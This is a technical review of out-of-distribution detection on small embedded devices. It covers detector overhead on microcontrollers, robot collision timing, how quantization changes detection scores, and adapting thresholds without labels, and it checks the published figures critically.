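Suppose a layer has two activations, with predicted means of 2.0 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2. If the real values are 2.5 and 1.0, the standardized errors are 1 and 0, and $\bar e_\ell$, the mean of their squares, is 0.5. If the real values are 2.0 and 2.0, the standardized errors are 0 and 5, and $\bar e_\ell$ is 12.5. The second score is much higher because the error of 1.0 is in an activation that normally varies by only 0.2. If the predictions are well calibrated, $\bar e_\ell$ averages about 1 on normal data, so engineers can use this average as a simple check that the detector is working.

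The predicting layers train on unlabeled normal data. An engineer can train them together with the classifier or add them to a finished, frozen one. Adding them later keeps at least 95% of the benefit for monitoring. By default, the method also blends $S$ with the softmax confidence to produce an uncertainty between 0 and 1. Lamaakal and colleagues fit this blend on labeled examples that include corrupted or OOD inputs, which a manufacturer may not have. The raw score $S$ doesn't need these examples and performs only slightly worse.

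The table gives Lamaakal and colleagues' measurements on a large and a small microcontroller. The first number in each cell is for the baseline network, and the second is for the network with SNAP-UQ.

| Board and task | Flash (KB) | Peak working memory (KB) | Latency (ms) | Energy (mJ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, speech | 220 → 182 | 84 → 70 | 60 → 52 | 2.1 → 1.7 |
| Large, photographs | 280 → 292 | 128 → 120 | 95 → 83 | 3.7 → 3.3 |
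| Small, speech | 140 → 118 | 60 → 51 | 170 → 113 | 6.0 → 4.7 |
| Small, photographs | 180 → 158 | 92 → 85 | 260 → 178 | 9.5 → 6.4 |

The network is faster with the detector in all four rows and smaller in three. Extra computation can't make the same network faster, so the two versions must differ in some other way. Lamaakal and colleagues attribute the difference to compilation. The SNAP-UQ version uses 8-bit integers, merges several operations into one, and skips some bookkeeping that the baseline does. But they also state that all methods shared the same backbone, quantization and integer code.

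The paper's latency breakdown doesn't resolve this. For speech on the small board, the backbone accounts for 81% of the baseline's latency and 86% of SNAP-UQ's. Given the total latencies in the table, the backbone takes 138 milliseconds in the baseline and 97 in SNAP-UQ, although its work should be identical in both. Two of the paper's tables also give different latencies, 88 and 79 milliseconds, for a simpler version with one measuring point. The comparison with the baseline therefore can't show how much latency the detector adds.

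The same breakdown gives a rough alternative estimate. The detector's own layers take 6% to 7% of the latency, or about six or seven milliseconds per input, and their parameters take up 28 KB. That would be 10% to 20% of the baselines' flash, a larger share than QUTE needs, but the detector would still fit on the small board.

The energy figures from Lamaakal and colleagues need the most caution. Dividing energy by latency gives a power of 33 to 42 milliwatts on both boards. They cite data sheets for the same two chips that Ghanathe and Wilton used, whose typical draws Ghanathe and Wilton give as 285 milliwatts for the larger board and 25 for the smaller. The reported energy looks several times too low, at least for the larger board.

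### What the extra milliseconds buy

For OOD detection, the gain over the plain network's softmax confidence is mostly small. The table gives AUROC for three pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. A full ensemble, which trains and runs several complete networks, serves as a compute-heavy reference. G-ODIN is a specialized OOD detector that perturbs the input before scoring it, a step that requires a backward pass in ODIN.

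| Method | Digits vs. clothing | Known words vs. other audio | CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 7% | 90% | 88% |
| Full ensemble | 78% | 91% | 92% |
| Early-exit ensemble | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| G-ODIN | 40% | 74% | 95% |
| QUTE | 84% | 91% | 91% |
| SNAP-UQ | 86% | 92% | 94% |

The plain network scored 7% on handwritten digits because it was nearly always more confident about a picture of a shirt or shoe than about a digit it had classified correctly. QUTE fixes this, but so does the early-exit ensemble. In the other two tests, QUTE gains only one and three points over the plain network. Ghanathe and Wilton describe QUTE as on par with earlier methods for OOD inputs and recommend considering a specialized OOD detector as well, especially for large models.

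SNAP-UQ has the highest figures for digits and speech and comes within a point of G-ODIN for photographs, but these leads are too small to settle which method is best. All the other values in Lamaakal and colleagues' table are identical to those Ghanathe and Wilton published, but the two groups trained their networks differently. For speech, Ghanathe and Wilton used ten classes and 10 passes through the data, while Lamaakal and colleagues used twelve classes and 80 passes. This could easily cause a difference of one or two points. The SNAP-UQ paper also gives two figures for the default method on digits, 86% in this table and 94% in a later one.

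All these figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because both groups excluded misclassified ID inputs from the test. Krumpl and colleagues' results for the softmax baseline show how much this exclusion can help a confidence-based score. On CIFAR-10, SNAP-UQ would still have to flag 35% of correctly classified photographs to catch 95% of the house numbers, or 44% according to another table in the paper.

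A Mahalanobis score computed at the same two layers came within two points of SNAP-UQ in all three tests and needed only about 5 KB of storage. For a product that only has to detect new kinds of input, the more elaborate SNAP-UQ offers little advantage.

The evidence for both methods is stronger on corrupted inputs. Lamaakal and colleagues tested input streams with gradually worsening noise, blur or echo, and counted how many inputs passed between a fall in accuracy and the alarm. For speech, the median was 41 inputs with SNAP-UQ, 55 with the early-exit ensemble and 67 with the plain network's confidence. With thresholds set to catch 90% of the affected inputs, SNAP-UQ raised false alarms on 3.1% of clean speech, against 6.4% for softmax scores. QUTE also beat the plain network in such tests. These detectors therefore suit device makers who want to know when a microphone is failing or a lens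 is dirty.

### A robot that recognized the obstacle too late

QUTE and SNAP-UQ add a few layers to a network that the device already runs. Detectors for robots and vehicles often use a separate network, so that the same detector can work with any navigation software. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested a separate-network detector on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research. The robot's computer was a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap board with four 1.4 GHz cores.

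The detector was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and learns to reconstruct the image from that code. Training pulls the codes of normal images toward a standard bell curve, and the OOD score measures how far a new image's code departs from that curve. Computing the score requires only the half of the network that compresses images. The team trained the detector on 2,350 street photographs and then on about 600 images of the robot's track, always with a clear lane. An image with an obstacle in the lane counted as OOD.

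In each trial, the robot drove toward an obstacle that started 70 centimeters away and was supposed to stop as soon as the score crossed the threshold. It stopped in time in 35 of 40 trials (87.5%), but with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 95%. Every trial had an obstacle, so the success rate doesn't measure unnecessary stops, which would have been common because the threshold accepted only 80% of normal images.

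In all five collisions, the robot photographed the obstacle before reaching it and the detector scored the image above the threshold, but the result came after the impact. Most of the delay was the detector's running time, while passing images and commands between programs took almost no time.

The median run took 0.54 seconds, during which the camera recorded about 16 more frames. When a run finished, the detector took the newest image and skipped the others. If an obstacle appears just after a run begins, the detector can't detect it until the end of the next run, so the reaction can take up to two runs. Before every collision, the last two runs were both slower than the median. In the slowest case, they took 1.20 and 1.33 seconds, 2.5 seconds in total.

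Yuhas and colleagues suspect that the operating system was the cause. The robot ran ordinary Linux, which shares the processor fairly among programs but doesn't guarantee that an urgent one will finish on time. Lowering the threshold or slowing the robot would have prevented some of the collisions, but the first would have caused more false stops and the second longer journeys.

### Making the detector faster

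Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, looked for savings in the whole process from camera image to alarm. Their search program tried combinations of image size, color and resizing method, kept the best and recombined them. They then tested the best combinations at different numerical precisions on a Jetson Nano and on a Raspberry Pi with a Coral accelerator, a small chip that runs neural networks.

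This cut response time by 37.5% and lowered AUROC by 3.5% for an autoencoder similar to the 2021 one. It cut response time by 51.2% and lowered AUROC by 0.7% for a detector based on optical flow, which tracks how each part of the picture moves between frames.

Part of the saving comes from using smaller images, which can lose the detail needed for detection. With color images of 26 × 26 pixels, the autoencoder detected unusual brightness with an AUROC of 82% but detected rain no better than chance, so testing on brightness alone would have missed the failure on rain.

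Some standard ways to speed up software also failed. Splitting the autoencoder-based detector into several processes, so that one could prepare an image while another analyzed the previous one, slowed the response on every device tested. On the Jetson, the CPU using 8-bit numbers was faster than the GPU for small images. The Coral chip didn't support one function in the original networks, so the team had to replace it and, for the autoencoder, change what the network learned. Engineers can't predict these effects from the number of operations, so they have to measure response times on the actual device.

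### Meeting a deadline while other software runs

For safety, a detector's slowest response matters more than its average speed. Execution time is how long a program takes when it has the processor to itself, and response time adds the time spent waiting for other programs. A real-time deadline limits response time, and the detector has to meet it even in the worst case.

Even simple software can take much longer in the worst case than on average. Yuhas and Easwaran measured a lane-following program that finds road markings without a neural network. With nothing else running, it took 40 milliseconds on average and 134 milliseconds at worst.

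A Duckiebot robot tested in 2022 had a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory and a real-time version of Linux. It ran a lane follower, an optical-flow OOD detector and a small neural network that recognized rubber ducks, traffic cones and other robots. The test used confetti to simulate snow, which the detector had never seen in training. A detector of this kind took 53 milliseconds on average when running alone. With all three programs running, the detector always responded within 800 milliseconds and stopped the robot in time, and the lane follower also met its deadlines.

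The slowest response in a demonstration took 800 milliseconds, which is longer than the typical detector run in 2021. But four of the five collisions that year followed runs longer than 800 milliseconds, so eliminating the slowest runs may matter more than improving the typical one. A response slower than the demonstration's slowest is still possible, though.

The object recognizer took 163 milliseconds on average when it ran alone, but became drastically slower when all three programs ran together. Yuhas and Easwaran attribute the slowdown to contention, because the processor was close to full use and the programs had filled all 2 GB of memory, which forced the system to keep moving data to and from much slower storage. The delay did no harm on this robot because the recognizer only drew boxes on a display. In a car that brakes for the pedestrians it recognizes, adding an OOD detector in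 this way could make the car react later to ordinary pedestrians.

Reserving memory and a processor core for each critical program would reduce the contention. Running the detector on every third frame would too, but it would then detect new obstacles later. A vehicle maker could also avoid most of the extra computation by computing the OOD score from features that the recognizer already produces, as QUTE and SNAP-UQ do for classifiers. But the detector would then depend on the network it is supposed to check, and would fail if that network crashed or fell behind.

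Published microcontroller timings exclude delays from other tasks competing for the processor. Lamaakal and colleagues averaged 1,000 runs with interrupts disabled. Interrupts are the signals that sensors and radios use to request processor time. Disabling them is a fair way to compare detectors, but a product that reads a sensor and sends radio messages while running a detector will sometimes respond more slowly.

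### How much time does braking leave?

The time available to a detector depends on the vehicle's speed, since braking takes up part of the distance to the obstacle. Suppose an obstacle becomes visible at distance $D$, the vehicle travels at speed $v$ and brakes with deceleration $a$, and the brakes need a time $t_b$ to respond. If each detector run takes at most $C$ seconds and the reaction can take two runs, the vehicle stops in time when

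$$v\,(2C + t_b) + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D$$

Solving for $C$ gives the longest run the vehicle can afford:

$$C \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a} - t_b\right)$$

Take an obstacle visible at 40 meters, firm braking at 6 m/s² and brakes that respond in 0.2 seconds.

| Speed | Braking distance | Longest detector run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | 16 m | 0.76 s |
| 60 km/h | 23 m | 0.41 s |
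| 70 km/h | 32 m | 0.12 s |
| 80 km/h | 41 m | None |

The time available for detection shrinks much faster than the speed grows. A detection run of 0.8 seconds would be slightly too slow at 50 km/h and far too slow at 70 km/h. At 80 km/h, even an instant alarm comes too late, so the vehicle has to drive more slowly or use a longer-range sensor.

Filtering out false alarms also uses up some of the time available to react. If the vehicle waits for five flagged images in a row, the reaction can take six runs instead of two, and the limit per run at 50 km/h falls from 0.76 to 0.25 seconds. The vehicle can recover some of that time by slowing gently at the first flagged image and braking hard only once later images confirm the detection.

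## Does compressing the network weaken detection?

Converting a network from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers usually weakens OOD detection only slightly, provided the network keeps its accuracy. Converting it to 4 bits often weakens detection much more. Compression can also shift the detection scores, so a threshold chosen on the original network may cause too many false alarms or missed OOD inputs.

### Rounding, retraining and pruning

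As in the earlier example of training with 8-bit weights, quantization stores a number $w$ as an integer $\bar w = \operatorname{round}(w/s)$, which represents the value $s\,\bar w$. Many numbers share the same scale $s$.

Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127 and the scale is 1/127. With 4 bits, they run from −7 to 7 and the scale is 1/7.

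| Original weight | 8-bit integer | Value it represents | 4-bit integer | Value it represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 38 | 0.299 | 2 | 0.286 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |

The largest possible rounding error is 18 times bigger with 4 bits than with 8, and small weights round to zero. Extreme values also increase rounding error. If one activation reaches 10 while the others stay between −1 and 1, the scale has to cover the larger value, which leaves only 27 of the 255 8-bit levels for the others.

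Post-training quantization rounds the values in a trained network. An engineer runs a small set of ordinary inputs through the network to find the range of each layer's activations, and uses those ranges to set the rounding scales. Quantization-aware training applies the rounding during training, so the network learns weights that still work after rounding. A small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, which would give a gradient of zero, so the training program ignores the rounding in the backward pass. Both methods are applied before deployment, so the device needs no backpropagation.

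Pruning removes the weights that contribute least to the output. Setting scattered weights to zero can shrink the stored network, but many chips multiply by the zeros anyway and run no faster. Removing whole filters saves computation on any chip.

### Why accuracy can hold while scores move

A classifier's answer depends only on which logit is highest. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, use a simple condition: if rounding moves every logit by at most $\varepsilon$, the top class cannot change as long as it leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. OOD scores have no such margin. In this example, rounding moves each logit by at most 1:

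| Network | Logits | Softmax probability | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 8, 3, 1 | 0.992 | 8.01 |
| Quantized | 7, 4, 1 | 0.950 | 7.05 |

The predicted class is the same, but a threshold of 7.5 on the energy score accepts the input before quantization and flags it afterwards.

With 8 bits, the errors can be far smaller than this. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares an 8-bit vision transformer with its original on almost 965,000 inputs. The largest logit error per input had a median of 0.0002 and stayed below 0.015 for 99% of inputs. Errors of that size matter only for inputs almost exactly at the threshold. 8-bit conversion affects other networks more. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), it lowered Wide ResNet-50's accuracy by only one or two points but lowered its AUC, which measures how well its scores rank the cases, by eight points.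 ResNet-50 lost 6.5 points of accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues found that 4-bit weights changed the predicted class for 3% to 6% of inputs, but changed the closest match in a similarity search for 33% to 46%. Training pushes the score of the right class above the others, but it doesn't push the features of the closest match away from those of the second closest. A nearest-neighbor OOD detector may be less affected than the similarity search, because its score is the distance to a neighbor, and a different neighbor may be almost equally far away.

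### A study that found large losses

In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) quantized small vision transformers after training. Some had been trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes, while others had first been trained on the much larger ImageNet-22k. They used the highest softmax probability as the OOD score and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, with OOD images as the positive class. Random guessing would score about 17.5% on this measure.

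| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy, 32-bit | Accuracy, 8-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit | Loss in detection, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT3 | ImageNet-22k | 82.7% | 82.6% | 65.3% | 19.2 |
| DeiT3 | ImageNet only | 81.3% | 81.2% | 66.9% | 12.0 |
| ViT | ImageNet-22k | 81.3% | 81.2% | 64.8% | 15.0 |
| ViT | ImageNet only | – | – | – | 9.5 |

Kuang and Wong report the detection losses as percentages without saying whether they are absolute or relative, but other figures in the paper show that they are absolute points. The ImageNet-only DeiT3 was 3.3 points better at detection than its counterpart at full precision and 10.5 points better at 4 bits. The gap grew by 7.2 points, which is the difference between their reported losses of 19.2 and 12.0. The gap between the two ViT networks shrank from 7.6 to 2.1 points, and this change of 5.5 points also matches the difference between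 their losses of 15.0 and 9.5.

This check also qualifies the paper's conclusion that large-scale pretraining may make detection less robust to 4-bit rounding. The ViT pretrained on the larger collection lost more, but it started 7.6 points ahead and was still 2.1 points ahead at 4 bits. For DeiT3, the two training recipes also differed in data augmentation, so the larger collection may not be the cause. Kuang and Wong suggest that augmentation helps networks tolerate rounding. A manufacturer should test augmentation before relying on it, because Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, one of the augmentations involved, weakened detection at full precision.

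### A study that found improvements

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) ran more than 700,000 evaluations on ten CLIP-type models, which classify a picture by comparing its features with those of written class descriptions. The team tested 16 quantization methods, half of which involved retraining, using six OOD scores and nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

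Bouguerra and colleagues focus their 8-bit analysis on evaluations in which accuracy fell by less than 2% of its original value. In these, average AUROC changed little for nine of the ten models, ranging from roughly 3% lower to 1% higher depending on the quantization method. It rose by between 2.5% and 18.3% for ConvNeXt, the only convolutional network. These changes are relative, so a rise from 80% to 84% counts as 5%.

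The filter matters a great deal because only 48% of the 8-bit evaluations passed it. Across all 8-bit evaluations, no method gave ConvNeXt a meaningful overall gain, with changes in average AUROC ranging from −2.6% to +0.1%. A manufacturer can reasonably discard a compressed network that loses accuracy, but the filter may also favor certain datasets, so the gain of up to 18.3% may not predict what another ConvNeXt would achieve.

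The proposed explanation is that quantization filters the features. Rounding adds noise in every direction, but the features vary more in some directions than in others. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 hardly matters in a direction where the features have a standard deviation of 10, but it is as large as the signal where they have a standard deviation of 0.5. Bouguerra and colleagues argue that the directions with little variation carry fine textures, which can make a convolutional network overconfident about an unfamiliar object with a familiar surface. Obscuring these textures with noise would force the network to rely more on overall shape.

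Some of their measurements support this. In one CLIP model, quantization raised the accuracy of the eight strongest directions alone and lowered the accuracy of the directions beyond the 64th. This shows that rounding damages the weak directions more, but not that the damage causes the better OOD detection. To show that, the researchers would have to remove the weak directions from an unquantized ConvNeXt and see whether detection improves by a similar amount.

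If the explanation is right, compression could weaken two scores that the study didn't test. The Mahalanobis score gives extra weight to deviations in weak directions, and ViM measures the part of the features outside the strong directions. In the direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, rounding noise of the same size would double a normal input's average contribution to the squared Mahalanobis distance, from 1 to 2. Recomputing the covariance matrix on the compressed network would bring the average back to 1, but the noise would still obscure real deviations.

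### What explains the disagreement?

The results depend largely on the number of bits. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, only 12% of Bouguerra and colleagues' evaluations kept accuracy within 2% of the original, and even among those, AUROC fell for every model except ConvNeXt. Kuang and Wong rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. The three networks with published accuracies in the table lost 18% to 21% of their original accuracy, so none would have met the 2% limit. Rounding the activations to 4 bits instead of 8 caused about half to two-thirds of that loss.

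Retraining also matters, though the choice of method can matter more. Kuang and Wong quantized only after training. In Bouguerra and colleagues' evaluations, accuracy fell by more than 5% in 44.1% of cases without retraining and 25.0% with it. But one method without retraining had such drops in 5.6% of cases, compared with 62.0% for the simplest. The better method rotates the features before rounding, which spreads extreme values over many entries. For example, a rotation can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but needs half the range.

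Model type mainly explains the large improvements, nearly all of which came from ConvNeXt. Transformers did worse at 4 bits in both studies, one of which tested CLIP-type transformers and the other ordinary ones, so for a device maker using a transformer, the studies agree more than their titles suggest. Neither study tested networks small enough for a typical microcontroller.

### Simulated rounding and real chips

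Bouguerra and colleagues simulated quantization on graphics cards. The software rounds each number to an allowed level, then converts it back to floating point for the calculation. This allows a fair comparison of many methods but leaves out differences between chips.

In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same 8-bit ResNet-50, with the same scales, on several processors. Results from two processors with the same integer routines matched on all 1,000 test images. Results from pairs with different routines matched on only 958 to 965, although overall accuracy stayed about the same. A Qualcomm neural processing unit did not use the supplied scales, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without an error message. Compression can also slow a network down. An older processor without suitable integer instructions took 1.65 times as long with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones.

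Simulation can also hide damage to a detector. In *EdgeZSAD*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a manufacturing-defect detector on Qualcomm chips. In the part of the network they examined most closely, the error was 0.9% in simulation but 3.5% on the chip. The software had given one set of values a range almost six times too wide, and the chip apparently processed those values with 8 bits instead of the 16 the model specified. Correcting the range cut the chip's error to 1.3% but left the simulated error almost unchanged. Across the whole network, the correction recovered 90% to 98% of the detection performance lost to quantization.

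### Autoencoder detectors on small boards

Detectors based on variational autoencoders seem more sensitive to rounding than ordinary classifiers. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, converted three of them to 8 bits after training, for a Raspberry Pi with a Coral accelerator. Their own detector shrank from 8.7 to 2.4 MB, and its running time fell from 149 to 58 milliseconds. All three lost some detection performance. Feng and colleagues describe their own detector's loss as larger than is usual for classifiers, citing an ImageNet classifier whose accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 79.5%.

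They suspect the final step, where the detector converts its integers back into means and variances and calculates a score from them. Rounding errors carry over into that score, whereas a classifier only has to pick the largest integer in its output.

Retraining can prevent compression from weakening detection. In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) compressed a detector of unusually bright scenes for a small robot. Quantization-aware training cut the model from 67 to 18 MB and raised its AUROC above the original 85.2%. The test covered only one kind of unfamiliar input, so it doesn't show that retraining helps in general.

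Training loss is a poor guide to how far the same detector can be pruned. The loss, which mainly measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs images, stayed steady until about 60% of the network was removed, but AUROC dropped sharply after about 50%.

Pruning can improve a classifier's OOD detection when it is done for that purpose, as in *DICE* (2021), rather than to save computation. But Xu and Yang (2024) found in *ITP* that the weights that matter most for familiar data can still produce overconfident answers on OOD inputs. Their method therefore also removes weights separately for each input, which adds computation on the device.

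### Corrupted images and smaller networks

Compression can also change how accurately a network classifies degraded images of known classes. Bouguerra and colleagues found that 8-bit networks were on average 8.9% more accurate than the originals on noisy, blurred or otherwise altered images, but less accurate on images in unusual styles. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights barely changed accuracy on clean images but lowered it on corrupted ones. A small transformer lost more than four points on sketches.

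Choosing a smaller network from the start also saves memory. While developing QUTE, Ghanathe and Wilton trained four networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images. Calibration error measures the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Network size | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
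| 1 block | 72% | 20% | 0.28 |
| 2 blocks | 78% | 21% | 0.25 |
| 3 blocks | 87% | 27% | 0.25 |
| 4 blocks | 89% | 25% | 0.43 |

On corrupted images, the largest network was right only a quarter of the time, but its average confidence was about 68%. The three-block network was slightly more accurate on these images and about 52% confident, but it was two points less accurate on clean ones. These networks were small from the start, so the result is not direct evidence about quantization. It also covers only known classes, and a network that is less overconfident about a blurred dog may still mistake a new animal for a dog. Still, a device maker with limited memory could test a smaller 8-bit network before quantizing a larger one to 4 bits.

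### Refitting the threshold

AUROC can stay the same after compression while a fixed threshold stops working. When Bansal and colleagues pruned a second detector, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs rose together, so the detector could still separate them, but a threshold chosen before pruning would have been too low.

Suppose familiar inputs have an average score of 10 and OOD inputs an average of 5, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 6.7 then accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The table shows what happens if compression shifts every score by 1 and the threshold stays at 6.7.

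| Scores after compression | False alarms on familiar inputs | OOD inputs caught | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 5% | 80% | 96% |
| All 1 lower | 13% | 91% | 96% |
| All 1 higher | 2% | 64% | 96% |

The upward shift is more dangerous because the device seems to improve. It raises fewer false alarms but misses 36% of OOD inputs, up from 20%.

Refitting the threshold takes little work. The engineer repeats the usual procedure with held-out familiar inputs, running the compressed network on the chip that will ship. With 1,000 independent inputs, the true false-alarm rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%. The engineer should also recompute any stored class averages, covariance matrices or clipping limits from the compressed network's features, and repeat the process for each chip whose arithmetic differs.

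A new threshold corrects a shift in the scores but can't restore lost separation between in-distribution and OOD scores. To detect such a loss, the manufacturer has to compare AUROC and FPR95 before and after compression, using OOD inputs like those the device may encounter. If detection has worsened but accuracy hasn't, the options include keeping the most sensitive layers at higher precision, using quantization-aware training, or switching to a score that is less sensitive to rounding.

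## Can a device adapt its detector alone, without gradients?

A device can adapt its detector without gradients by moving the threshold, storing new examples or changing the network's weights. Moving the threshold uses almost no resources, and changing the weights uses the most. All three can fail because, without labels, the device can't distinguish a harmless change in its surroundings from the inputs it should flag.

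### Why a fixed detector goes stale

A manufacturer sets the detector's threshold using normal data collected before the device is sold. When a customer later mounts the camera at a different height, winter arrives or a new person wears the sensor, normal inputs begin to score as unusual.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this effect on features from image, text and document models. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of normal inputs flagged 19.4% of normal test data. The features had become more spread out, so correcting only their average closed none of this gap. Correcting the spread as well closed about 75% of it when the correction used the true test statistics, but only about 38% when it used estimates from the stream.

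A larger change makes the detector less reliable. In *When Normality Shifts*, Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026) built a detector of synthetic speech by fitting a Mahalanobis score to genuine recordings. They set its threshold to flag 1% of genuine speech, but it flagged 20.2% of recordings from other sources, many of them compressed.

### Moving the threshold

The simplest adaptation tracks a quantile of recent scores. Let $r$ be a strangeness score, where higher means less familiar, and let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs the device should flag. After each input, the device adjusts its threshold $q$ by

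$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,(f-\alpha)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the device flagged the input and 0 if it didn't, and $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each flag raises the threshold by 0.095 and each unflagged input lowers it by 0.005. The changes cancel when the device flags one input in 20. The device needs no labels and stores only the threshold itself.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, combined quantile tracking with a score for microcontrollers that compares each input with recent ones. The device measures how far the class probabilities and features have moved from those one, two and four inputs earlier, whether the predicted class has changed, and how unsure the current prediction is. A small formula turns these signals into an uncertainty $U_t$ between 0 and 1. The engineer fits the formula before deployment, using labeled examples that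 include corrupted and OOD inputs. The device then blends $U_t$ with the highest softmax probability $C_t$:

$$r_t = 0.7\,U_t + 0.3\,(1-C_t)$$

By default, the device withholds its answer when $r_t$ reaches the tracked 90th percentile, and a separate control keeps withheld answers to 15% in the long run. At 8 bits per number, a history of 16 inputs, each with 32 compressed features and ten class probabilities, takes 672 bytes.

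The table gives measurements on the same two boards that Ghanathe and Wilton used for QUTE. The first number in each cell is for the plain network and the second for the network with TCUQ.

| Board and task | Code size (KB) | Latency (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large, speech | 295 → 300 | 22.9 → 24.0 |
| Large, photographs | 344 → 356 | 58.3 → 59.5 |
| Small, speech | 85 → 93 | 160 → 169 |
| Small, photographs | 188 → 201 | 291 → 298 |
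| Small, digits | 100 → 108 | 5.0 → 5.6 |

TCUQ adds 2% to 12% to the latency, and on the larger board it adds about 3 KB of working memory. These figures need an independent check because they are nearly identical to Ghanathe and Wilton's figures for QUTE. All three code sizes on the small board match QUTE's to the kilobyte, although QUTE adds classifier heads and TCUQ adds a history and the code to compare its entries.

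In the OOD tests used for QUTE, TCUQ reached an AUROC of 91% on unknown audio and 93% on house numbers, compared with 90% and 88% for the plain network. These figures don't test the threshold tracking. In a more informative ablation on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the full method detected drops in accuracy with an AUPRC of 54%, compared with 50% without the streaming calibration and 46% without the comparisons over time. But CIFAR-10 photographs are unrelated, so a change of class from one to the next is normal. Data from a real camera or microphone would be a better test because successive inputs resemble each other.

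Quantile tracking also has a basic weakness because it fixes how often the device raises an alarm rather than how strange an input must be to trigger one. If mud covers a lens for a week, all the scores rise and the threshold rises with them. The device eventually returns to withholding about 10% of its answers, even if most of its answers are now wrong.

### When the stream already contains OOD inputs

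OOD inputs in the stream push the tracked threshold up, which makes the device miss more of them. Suppose normal inputs have strangeness scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and OOD inputs score from 12 to 14. A threshold of 9.5 flags 5% of normal inputs and catches every OOD input. The table shows the results when the device instead resets its threshold using 1,000 unlabeled inputs.

| OOD inputs in the stream | 95th percentile | OOD inputs caught | Median-based threshold | OOD inputs caught |
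| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.5 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 100 | 13.0 | 50 | 10.6 | 100 |
| 200 | 13.5 | 50 | 11.9 | 200 |

The 95th percentile always leaves 50 inputs above it, so with 200 OOD inputs the device misses 150.

The median-based threshold, which Niekurzak and colleagues tested, holds up better. It uses the median score $m$ and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from $m$:

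$$q = m + c\cdot\text{MAD}$$

The engineer uses normal data to choose $c$ before deployment. In the example, the median is 5 and the MAD is 2.5, so a threshold of 9.5 requires $c = 1.8$. A few extreme scores barely change the median or the MAD, however extreme they are.

In Niekurzak and colleagues' tests with 5% synthetic speech in the stream, simply resetting the threshold to the 99th percentile cut the share of synthetic recordings caught from 70.7% to 17.2%. The median-based threshold still worked with up to 10% synthetic speech, as long as the genuine recordings resembled the original ones.

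Resetting the threshold didn't fix the detector on the recordings from other sources. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, had risen from 8.5% to 22.1%. The scores of genuine and synthetic speech overlapped so much that bringing false alarms back down sharply reduced the share of synthetic speech caught. As with compressed networks, changing the threshold couldn't reduce the overlap.

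### Storing suspicious inputs

A device can try to improve the separation itself by remembering what earlier OOD inputs looked like. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, extended the nearest-neighbor score with a store of suspected OOD features. Their score compares a new input's features $h$ with two collections:

$$s(h) = \text{sim}_{\text{ID}}(h) - \text{sim}_{\text{OOD}}(h)$$

The score is the input's cosine similarity to the $K$-th closest vector in a fixed dictionary of training features (ID similarity), minus its similarity to the fifth-closest vector in the OOD store (OOD similarity). A higher score here means the input is more familiar. An input with an ID similarity of 0.8 scores 0.5 if its OOD similarity is 0.3, but −0.1 if its OOD similarity is 0.9.

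The store is a priority queue, a list that keeps its least suspicious entry ready for replacement. When the store is full, a new input replaces that entry only if the input is less similar to the training data than the entry is. The engineer initially fills the store with random crops of training images that the network classifies with low confidence. The device then updates the store without changing any weights or running a backward pass.

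The table compares OODD with the plain nearest-neighbor score. Each cell gives the FPR95 before and after adding OODD.

| Known data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.0% → 36.0% | 24.3% → 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2% → 57.0% | 53.7% → 24.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 60.2% → 53.7% | 27.3% → 20.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 70.9% → 71.4% | 34.1% → 27.6% |

OODD more than halves the far-OOD error on CIFAR-100 but makes near-OOD detection slightly worse on two of the four datasets. On the full ImageNet test, ViM, which does not adapt, had a far-OOD error of 24.7%, lower than OODD's.

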